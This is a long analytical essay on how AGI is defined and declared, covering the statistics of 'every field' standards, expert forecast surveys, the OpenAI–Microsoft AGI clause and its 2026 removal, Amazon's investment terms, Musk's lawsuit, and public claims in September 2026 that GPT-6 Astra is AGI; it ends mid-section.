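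Suppose we divide mental work into 50 fields, and forecasters think a future AI system has a 95 per cent chance of reaching expert level in each. If the fields are independent, so that success in one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that it reaches expert level in all of them is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

To find the chance that it succeeds in at least 45, we add up the chances of exactly 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 failures, where the chance of exactly k failures is

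C(50, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k fields out of 50. The total is about 0.96. The same system would almost certainly satisfy a definition that said "nine fields in ten" and almost certainly fail one that said "every field". To have an even chance of succeeding in all 50, it would need a 98.6 per cent chance in each.

One very weak field can reduce a system's chance of meeting the standard more than a slight weakness in every field. If the system has a 99 per cent chance of success in each of 49 fields and a 20 per cent chance in the last, say comforting the bereaved, its average chance per field is higher than before, at 97 per cent, but its chance of succeeding in all 50 is only 12 per cent. If the definition says "every field", improving the 49 strong fields can raise that figure to 20 per cent at most.

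The result also depends on how finely we divide the work. If the chance of success in each field is 95 per cent, the chance of success in all of them is 60 per cent for ten broad fields, but less than one in 20,000 for 200 narrow ones. Someone who wants AGI to look distant can keep splitting fields, much as merging or splitting kinds of task can change the share of work AI does when we measure it by counting them.

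LEAP's definition allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in an occupation, but this helps less than it seems to because the system must still succeed in every occupation. Suppose each occupation consists of 20 tasks, and the system has an independent 95 per cent chance of beating the 90th percentile on each task. It then has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at 18 or more tasks in a given occupation, but only about a 2 per cent chance of doing so in each of 50 occupations.

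It is unrealistic, however, to assume that the results are independent, because different fields need some of the same abilities. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the system cannot remember what it learned last month, and that this would make it fail in every field. For its overall chance of success in each field to stay at 95 per cent, its chance when its memory works must be just under 99 per cent. The chance of succeeding in all 50 fields then rises from 8 to 57 per cent, while the chance of succeeding in at least 45 stays at 96 per cent. If the results were perfectly correlated, so that the system succeeded in all the fields or none, both chances would be 95 per cent.

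Correlation can also make success in every field less likely. If training for some fields always comes at the expense of others, every version of the system might fall short in two or three fields, with different ones each time. Each field could still have a 95 per cent chance of success, but no version would succeed in all 50.

Current AI has some weaknesses that affect many fields and others that are more isolated. Poor long-term memory affects almost every job, so fixing it should help in many fields at once. Trouble transcribing music, one of the failures on the Remote Labor Index, is probably more isolated and may need a separate fix. If the remaining gaps close together, AI could meet the top-expert standard soon after it becomes excellent in most fields, but the last few gaps would probably take a long time to close if each needs its own solution.

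### No person meets the standard

A person who is world-class in two unrelated fields is famous for it, and nobody is world-class in 50. People fail even much lower standards if they have to meet them in every field at once.

Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, against a large sample of adults. They say a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten, they say, could match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover.

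Few people would achieve the middle result, although it sounds like a description of an ordinary person. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental test tend to be good at others, so the true figure must be higher. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the figure is one in 11.

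Lowering the required level from top expert to median professional would not by itself allow humans to meet the standard, because no one alive is as good as the median professional in every profession. Humans fail mainly because the standard covers many fields and must be met in all of them.

The comparison would be fairer if it allowed for training. A reader of the essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggested that AGI should mean doing every computer task as well as a median person who has trained in it for a month. The writer largely agreed, as long as the AI could have the same training. Few people know the rules of chess, but nearly anyone could reach a modest standard in a month. Law and medicine take longer to learn, so the training period would have to vary. The standard would then compare the AI with a typical person who had trained in the field, which is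 possible for every field even though nobody has time to learn them all.

### Finding the best person in a field

Chess has a world ranking that shows whom a chess program has to beat, but nobody knows who the best nurse or history teacher is. There may not be a single best one, because a teacher who is superb with reluctant teenagers may be ordinary with university students.

Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to equal the highest human score in each faculty, but chose the 99th percentile because it is hard to say how uncertain a maximum is. The highest score in a sample of 1,000 people depends on which 1,000 took part, and a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly produce a higher one. A percentile is much more stable, which is a good practical reason for LEAP to use the 90th, even though people who talk about "matching the best" usually mean something higher.

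The best humans also keep improving, partly by using AI. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the work. To rule this out, they allow their hypothetical teams only the technology of 2010. LEAP similarly uses the performance of professionals in 2025 as its standard. Both approaches are versions of the fixed task list that hold people's abilities constant as well as their work.

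A baseline without modern tools can be misleading. Morris and colleagues, for example, would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has today's safety aids, since that is the real alternative. Similarly, someone deciding whether to replace a radiologist should compare the system with a radiologist who uses AI. A system could beat every unaided radiologist and still add nothing to a hospital where the radiologists already use it. Genewein and colleagues consider an even stricter test, in which a system counts as an ASI only if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They decide against it, partly because people would still have to direct such a system towards things they find worthwhile.

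### Reasons to set the bar high

The top-expert standard makes it difficult to declare AGI too early. A developer can always find a set of tasks on which its new model does better than most professionals. If the standard is "most work", critics have to argue about whether those tasks are representative, but if it is "every field", they only have to find one field in which the model is clearly worse than a skilled human. Legg's proposed test applies the same principle to typical human abilities. A system first has to pass tests of all the cognitive tasks people typically do. Teams then spend months searching for weaknesses, with access to every detail of the system, and it counts as AGI only if they find none.

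Taken literally, this standard would let a critic deny forever that AGI exists by inventing ever odder tasks. Morris and colleagues sensibly answer that the remaining failures eventually become so specialised or unusual that they make no practical difference. But an assessor who accepts this has returned to the standard of "nearly every field" and must again decide how many failures to ignore.

Supporters of a high bar also argue that it matches what people expect AGI to do. One reader of the essay about excluding humans disagreed with it, arguing that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans, because nearly everything interesting that humanity does is the work of people who can do what most others can't. People have also spent years reading that AGI could transform or destroy the world, so they will assume that anything called AGI has that kind of power, which an average person with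 a computer lacks.

This is a good argument for requiring a high level of ability, but a much weaker one for requiring it in every field. A system as good as the best virologists could help cure or cause a pandemic without being able to write a decent novel. AI research is an even clearer case, since a system that excelled at it could be used to improve its own abilities in other fields.

### Reasons to set it lower

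*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people who set very high standards for AGI mislead readers by accident. They present AGI as a human-level milestone, define it by what geniuses can do, and then conclude that human-level machines are a long way off. Readers who know only the conclusion are left unprepared for machines that are about as capable as they are.

A supporter of the high standard could answer that nobody uses it to judge people, and that a test for machines need not be one that humans can pass, just as we don't require a pilot to fly as fast as an aircraft. This answer works well enough if AGI is just a name for a powerful technology, but not if the aim is to say when a machine has general intelligence, because people are the only agreed example of it.

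The essay also objects that the higher level already has a name. It suggests "weak ASI" for a system about as capable as the best humans and "strong ASI" for one far beyond them. Genewein and colleagues nearly agree, writing that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI.

It is practical to group these two levels together because a machine that matches the best individual in every field may be able to match teams soon afterwards. A company that has a brilliant AI chemist can make thousands of copies of it, each with the same knowledge and memories. Genewein and colleagues add that such copies could work faster as computers improved and share what they learned almost directly, while people have to explain things to each other in words. If that is right, anyone who waits for the top-expert standard before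 using the word "AGI" will have little time to use it before "superintelligence" becomes the better word.

The large effects might also come before AI matches top experts in every field. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This standard is as high as any in the table, but it applies to only one field. They also cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress in AI about twice as fast as it did historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Even so, AI seems to be speeding up its own development while it still falls short of experts in many other fields.

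A government that waited to prepare until AI matched the best person in every field would be waiting for AI's weakest field to catch up, although its strongest fields would probably cause the first shocks. The top-expert standard guards well against exaggerated claims about AI's general abilities, but separate thresholds for fields such as AI research, biology and computer security would be much more useful for deciding when to act.

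### One word and two very different dates

LEAP's experts gave a median 80 per cent chance that AGI, as the survey defined it, would exist before 2100. A majority vote of the panel would decide whether it did. Assuming it happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

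Shortening this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", as journalists might easily do, would overstate the finding. The experts gave their dates on the assumption that AGI arrives this century, which they thought only 80 per cent likely. Multiplying that by the 50 per cent chance they gave for 2050 puts the overall chance by then at about 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough, since medians of many people's answers don't combine exactly.

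Legg's forecasts are far earlier. In the interview that The Decoder describes, he put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. On 25 November 2026 he gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Different definitions seem to explain only part of the gap between the two forecasts. Legg was forecasting a machine that does what most people can do, while LEAP was forecasting one that beats nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation. Legg's full AGI is a higher standard than LEAP's, because it includes achievements that a 90th-percentile professional never comes near, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, which is still at least 16 years before LEAP's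 median.

So most of the gap seems to come from different beliefs about how fast AI will improve. LEAP's extra conditions on price, commercial availability and the panel's agreement may explain a few years of it. Timing may also explain some of it, because the panel answered six months before Legg's latest forecast.

Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. That is a little later than Legg's date for minimal AGI and earlier than his date for full AGI. It is unclear how far the two disagree without knowing whether Hassabis is forecasting a system that would pass the Einstein Test.

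The wording of a question can matter as much as definitions or beliefs. In a 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When others were asked the same about every *occupation*, the year for a 50 per cent chance was 2116.

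An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the forecasts for tasks and for occupations were 69 years apart, a gap that Grace and colleagues found surprising and could not explain. The order of the questions may be one cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, the surveyed researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just been thinking about AI's weakest field, while those asked about tasks may have had typical tasks in mind.

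Another difference in wording had a large effect. Half the researchers estimated the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half estimated its probability by a given year. For all tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. A gap of a decade or two between forecasts from different surveys may therefore reflect no real disagreement.

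### Forecasts after the progress of 2026

We can tell whether people have changed their minds only by comparing forecasts that use the same definition at different times. Grace and colleagues' question about all tasks has barely changed since 2016. The answer was 2061 that year, 2060 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, after a year that included the release of ChatGPT.

Forecasts have changed faster recently. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of Lifland and his co-authors, gave a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, the whole group thought it would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The definition was the same both times, so the forecasters had changed their minds about the timing.

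LEAP has also asked the same people twice how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the averages rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Three-quarters of the panel stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

Many narrower predictions turned out to be much too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early.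 He had estimated a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

AI also beat forecasts on benchmarks. Todd expected it to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. The median LEAP expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 on the hardest problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd says AI had already reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

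Todd says one big reason his early forecasts were too slow is that progress had sped up in 2024 and, unsure whether the faster trend would last, he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Company leaders' forecasts were the most accurate. If they said something would happen in six months, it generally took six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years by the same factor would put AGI somewhere between 2028 and 2035. This is a rough guide, since a rule that works for six months may not work for several years, but even 2035 is well before 2050.

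These results are a good reason to expect earlier dates in the next survey, but we can't infer from them how much earlier. The forecasts that failed most badly were about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now were right, as Todd acknowledges. LEAP's AGI has to beat strong professionals in *every* desk occupation, so its date depends on the one where AI improves most slowly, perhaps social work or managing a hospital. Progress in mathematics brings that date much closer only if the same improvements will soon carry over to such work. The DeepMind Institute expects that they will. In its launch essay, it concedes that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon."

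## Contracts and incentives that make a developer's declaration matter

OpenAI had far more at stake in declaring AGI than a forecaster, who loses some credibility by naming the wrong year. Its agreements with Microsoft contained what people called the AGI clause, terms under which Microsoft's rights changed once OpenAI reached AGI. With billions of dollars tied to the word, the two companies needed to know who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and by what test. They tried several answers between 2019 and April 2026, then stopped making any of their terms depend on AGI.

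### From "pre-AGI" technology to a profit target

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI said that it needed a lot of money for computing power, and that building a product to earn it would change its focus. Instead, it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) follows the companies' AGI clause from this announcement to its end.

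Microsoft was therefore helping to pay for increasingly capable systems without acquiring any right to one that qualified as AGI. OpenAI later said on its website that its nonprofit's board would decide when it had reached AGI, using the charter's definition, and that Microsoft's licence did not cover such a system. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares in OpenAI, so they would not personally profit from the decision. But declaring AGI would benefit the organisation they ran and hurt Microsoft.

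These terms were poor for Microsoft because OpenAI applied the test, which was vague. They probably seemed acceptable in 2019 because AGI looked remote. By 2023 ChatGPT was a huge commercial success, and the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI's board declaring that it had achieved AGI. In the passage Willison quotes, the board "cut [its investors] a check for their capped return and said 'bye'".

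The two companies reached a new agreement that year. Under it, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement before it could treat this test as met. Microsoft therefore gained a say in the decision and a numerical threshold, while OpenAI lost much of its freedom to end the licence by declaring AGI.

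### What $100 billion in profit would show

The $100 billion figure came from a limit OpenAI had placed on what early investors could earn, so it marks the point at which the technology could generate enough profit to pay them in full. This is a sensible contract term because profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, and because Microsoft keeps its rights until the risk it took can pay off, before giving some of them up.

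Defining AGI as a system that earns $100 billion in profit can include systems that aren't AGI and exclude ones that are. Suppose a company sells a program that only translates between languages. If 100 million people pay $20 a month for it, the company takes in $24 billion a year. If half of that is profit, the program would reach $100 billion in a little over eight years and count as AGI.

Suppose a charity builds a system that can learn any job as quickly as a person can, and gives it away. The charity makes no profit, but the system might still meet the threshold if it could have earned the money, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. What a system could earn, however, depends on the market. A company that owned the only such system might easily make $100 billion, but if ten companies had equally good ones, competition could push the price so low that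 none of them ever would.

Basing the test on the ability to earn profits also gives up much of the advantage of using profits, which is that accountants can add up what a product has earned. Someone instead has to forecast what it could earn, and OpenAI and Microsoft had opposing interests in how high that forecast was.

The amount is also small compared with the value of the work described in OpenAI's charter. American wages total more than $10 trillion a year, so even $100 billion earned in a single year would be less than 1 per cent of them. Profits and wages measure different things, but a system could make this much money while people still did nearly all paid work.

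### An expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance profit against a social purpose. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of it, worth roughly $135 billion. The two companies signed a new agreement at the same time, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

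The announcement did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but they did not disclose the definition. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the test concerned profits, paid work or something else.

If the panel had said yes, OpenAI would have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would also have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure would no longer have been the only cloud service through which other companies' software could use OpenAI's models. Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods too, though that access was due to expire in 2030 anyway. But it would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.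 Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.

Microsoft stood to lose much less than under the 2019 terms, and OpenAI could no longer impose that loss without outside approval. OpenAI also gained, because Microsoft could no longer block a well-founded claim just by disagreeing.

The panel could only reject a declaration that came too early. The process OpenAI described began with a declaration by OpenAI, so if OpenAI had built AGI and chosen not to declare it, the panel would have had nothing to verify.

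### The end of the clause

The companies dropped the clause because of a dispute about cloud computing. OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft feared this would breach its contract with OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which relies on The Information for these details, reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, negotiated the changes personally.

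Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is the same as before, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure.

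OpenAI gained customers on other clouds and a cap on what it owes, but it could no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusivity but gained income that an announcement about AGI could not end.

OpenAI's announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Verge concluded the same. They are very probably right, since the payments now have a fixed end date and the exclusive rights are gone. The only open question is Microsoft's access to research methods, which the announcement does not cover. When people began calling GPT-6 Astra AGI five months later, no published term of the agreement depended on whether they were right.

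### When it pays to declare early or late

A company can gain from declaring AGI even without a clause like Microsoft's. The news would bring publicity, customers and job applicants, and might persuade investors to pay more for its shares. But it would also make regulation more likely. A company that has described its product as equal to a person in ability may also find it harder to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the harm the product did. A partner that loses rights because of the declaration may stop supplying money or computing power.

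Which side outweighs the other depends on the company's circumstances. The invented figures below, in billions of dollars, illustrate this for a company with the same AI system in every row.

| Company's situation | Payments it escapes | Publicity and investment | Partner's support lost | Regulation and lawsuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, small revenue | +2 | +3 | −12 | −4 | −11 |
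| AGI clause, large revenue | +20 | +3 | −12 | −4 | +7 |
| No clause, large revenue | 0 | +3 | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| No clause, about to sell shares to the public | 0 | +10 | 0 | −4 | +6 |

A company's interest in calling its system AGI can reverse three times even if the system stays the same. While the company is small, it has little revenue to share and depends heavily on its partner, so it does better by not declaring AGI. Once it is large, ending the payments by declaring AGI is worth more than the partner's support. If the two companies then scrap the clause that lets it do so, it has a slight reason to keep quiet again, until it wants to sell shares and has a reason to declare AGI.

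A panel like the one OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on changes the second row. Suppose the company thinks the panel is only 50 per cent likely to accept its claim, and that it would lose its partner's support either way. Its expected saving in payments falls from 20 to 10, and its total from +7 to −3. The panel discourages doubtful claims here only because the company would lose its partner's support even if its claim were rejected. If a rejected company kept that support and benefited from the publicity, it might as well make the claim.

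Microsoft's interests also changed. Under the early terms, it stood to lose rights when OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft described AGI as covering all tasks, while OpenAI's charter says "most". The higher bar suited Microsoft then, though it may have favoured that bar for other reasons. Since April 2026, its licence has had a fixed term. It remains a major shareholder, so it could profit if a declaration raised OpenAI's value.

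These incentives help in deciding how much weight to give a declaration, though they don't show whether it is true. If the company in the first row announced AGI at a likely cost of $11 billion, that would be some evidence that it believed the claim. The same announcement from the company in the last row would be weaker evidence, because that company has a good reason to make it even if it doesn't believe it.

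### Amazon's $35 billion

On 27 February 2026, while the AGI clause was still in force, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion first and another $35 billion later, "when certain conditions are met", according to its announcement. Many people came to believe that one condition was AGI.

Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, includes the letter setting out the $35 billion commitment. Amazon could buy the shares whenever it liked. It had to buy whatever remained if OpenAI listed its shares on an American stock market, or within five business days of receiving notice of a "Mandatory Funding Event". In the public copy, asterisks replace the definition of that event. Amazon's summary of the letter refers only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones".

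The claim that Amazon's investment in OpenAI might depend on AGI began with The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, published before the companies had agreed on terms. After they signed, GeekWire accurately described the link to AGI as speculation about a redacted passage. But James, writing for Tom's Hardware, presented "an IPO or AGI breakthrough" as the trigger in the signed contract, without saying that this was uncertain.

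Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But Altman ruled out only new deals that would end at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have. Amazon's payment would have started when OpenAI reached a milestone, so his statement could be true even if that milestone was AGI.

The filing shows that reaching a milestone separate from a stock market listing would oblige Amazon to pay, but not what that milestone was. It could have been AGI, a revenue target, or a technical result well short of AGI. The letter required OpenAI to notify Amazon within two business days of reaching it, so the company due to receive the money would also report that it was owed. The visible text mentions no outside verifier, though the hidden text may.

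Amazon has since paid the full $35 billion. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that it invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon gave no reason, and OpenAI had not gone public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing in June. That alone would not have forced Amazon to pay, because the letter required OpenAI both to send a formal notice and to make its filing public.

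Even if AGI was the other trigger, the payment is no evidence that OpenAI had reached it or any other milestone by July, because Amazon was free to buy the shares at any time. Amazon may have wanted to invest sooner once the April agreement let OpenAI sell through Amazon's cloud.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to declare it between 27 February and 27 April, when a single declaration could have brought it $35 billion from Amazon and started the process that would end its payments to Microsoft. The letter was also due to expire on 31 December 2028. If Amazon had not paid early, OpenAI could have lost the $35 billion by declaring AGI in January 2029 instead of at the start of December. Such a deadline gives a company a reason to declare AGI that is unrelated to its technology.

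### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

In early 2024, Elon Musk tried to have a California state court decide whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was AGI. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and later founded a competitor, xAI. In his original complaint, he alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and that Microsoft's licence therefore did not cover it. He cited the model's high scores in professional exams and a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers had called it an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system.

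This case was weak under most definitions of AGI. An incomplete version of AGI is not yet AGI, and exams test only a small part of what lawyers or doctors do. GPT-4 scores 27 out of 100 on the ten-ability scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later devised. GPT-4 was even further from outperforming people at most paid work.

Musk had a better argument about who was deciding. OpenAI had replaced most of its board after the directors briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, and Musk alleged that the new board was poorly equipped to judge independently whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Declaring AGI would have given OpenAI more freedom under the licence, but the company depended on Microsoft for money and computing. Musk was in effect accusing OpenAI of delaying the declaration to please Microsoft. He was not a neutral critic, since a ruling in his favour would have hurt a competitor.

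Musk dropped the state case and sued again in federal court a few months later. By the trial in April 2026, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* lists the claims before the jury as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with the question of whether Microsoft had assisted in the breach.

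On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it immediately (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult because there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

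The court therefore never decided whether GPT-4 was AGI. It probably would not have decided this even if Musk had sued in time, because jurors could have decided whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets without judging how intelligent its model was.

*Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, cites the case as evidence that private individuals are poorly placed to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. The AGI clause was similarly hard for outsiders to enforce. Microsoft had no reason to argue that its own licence had lapsed. OpenAI could have argued it but chose not to, and Musk was not a party to the contract.

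### The promise to help a rival

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a like-minded, safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. This promise also depends on OpenAI's own judgment, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

The promise to step aside was still in place in April 2026, when Willison found that OpenAI's charter had not changed since at least March 2019. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, also lists the commitment as kept, "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter". But Altman's statement of principles from the same month leaves it out and, according to Index.vn, puts more weight on remaining competitive. The omission doesn't cancel the promise, but may show how seriously the company's leaders now take it.

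The incentives here are simpler than with Microsoft. OpenAI would give up its business if it recognised that a rival had met the conditions, and it loses nothing obvious by never doing so. It can say that the rival is careless about safety, has different values or is further from AGI than it looks. No rival has a contract that entitles it to OpenAI's help.

OpenAI's claims about its own progress limit what it can plausibly say about other developers. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, so the two companies appear to be about equally close to AGI. If OpenAI thought it had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, it would need a good reason to give Anthropic a much lower one.

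Even then, the wording offers a way out. Suppose each company has a 60 per cent chance, the two chances are independent, and each is equally likely to be first if both succeed. The chance that Anthropic succeeds within two years is above half, which is the charter's typical trigger. But the chance that it succeeds *before OpenAI does* is the chance that it succeeds alone, plus half the chance that both succeed:

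0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.42.

On that reading, OpenAI would have no duty to help an evenly matched rival, because neither company would have a better than even chance of reaching AGI first. OpenAI would have to admit that it had fallen behind before the promise applied.

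## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived, tested against the definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a few days two of the most powerful people in the AI industry had said publicly that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a test that would show whether he was right. To judge their claims, we need to know exactly what they said, which system they meant and which definition of AGI to test it against.

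### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talked about AGI in an interview recorded before the launch and again at a press briefing on launch day. In the interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that "in some ways" we were now in the AGI era. He predicted that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way.

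Brockman went further at the briefing. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said "I think we're there", according to the Washington Post report quoted in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

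OpenAI's president, Brockman, believed that AGI had arrived but was unsure which model to credit. When someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he did not make a declaration. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler reproduces in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

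Brockman came closest to defining AGI in the Stratechery interview, after the interviewer suggested that it might require a model that keeps learning. He answered that the real question was whether a system could learn from a user and adapt to that user's needs, and that whether it stored its memories in its parameters or in written notes was a detail. This resembles the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which was about learning to solve new problems, much more than the one in OpenAI's charter, which is about paid work.

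Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived'*, prints the whole post, which is five short sentences long. One is about the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI used to train Astra, and in another Huang promises that 400,000 more of the company's processors will soon come online. He doesn't define AGI, and the only evidence he gives is the speed of progress since ChatGPT.

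*OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast a few days before the launch that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and that he would call it "an irrelevant marketing term". The evidence for this remark is thin, because the post lists The Guardian as a source but does not name the podcast, and its writer claims to be an AI model.

The remark would fit with what Altman said in 2024, when he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. But in July 2026 he was still using the word seriously, saying that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report by 龙 on another podcast. Saying that a model is near the threshold implies that there is one, so the two remarks are hard to reconcile unless he changed his mind over the summer.

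### How a personal opinion became a company declaration

Many readers will have concluded that OpenAI had officially announced AGI under its charter. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributes the claim to "the company" and then gives the charter's definition. Kagi's news summary (2026) attributes to OpenAI the claim that Astra "had crossed the threshold", and also includes the charter's definition. The summary omits Brockman's uncertainty about which model would turn out to be AGI and his statement that readers should decide for themselves.

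Constantin linked the same remarks to a different definition, the one on OpenAI's website about systems that are generally smarter than humans. Some readers were therefore told that Astra could do most valuable work better than people, and others that it was smarter than people. Brockman made neither claim in the published remarks.

Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, was more careful, pointing out the next day that OpenAI had made no official declaration and that announcing an era is different from testing Astra for AGI and finding that it passed. He compared Astra to the first smartphone, which began the smartphone era without most of the features of later ones. The comparison is a little generous, since the first smartphone did qualify as a smartphone, while an "AGI era" could begin with a system that isn't AGI.

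The difference matters because people could test a claim under the charter by investigating how much paid work Astra does better than humans. Brockman's version gave OpenAI much of the publicity of a declaration but committed it to very little. The timing was also convenient, because a company about to sell shares has more to gain than most from talk of AGI. Kagi notes that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market flotation that might value it at $850 billion.

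### Earlier announcements

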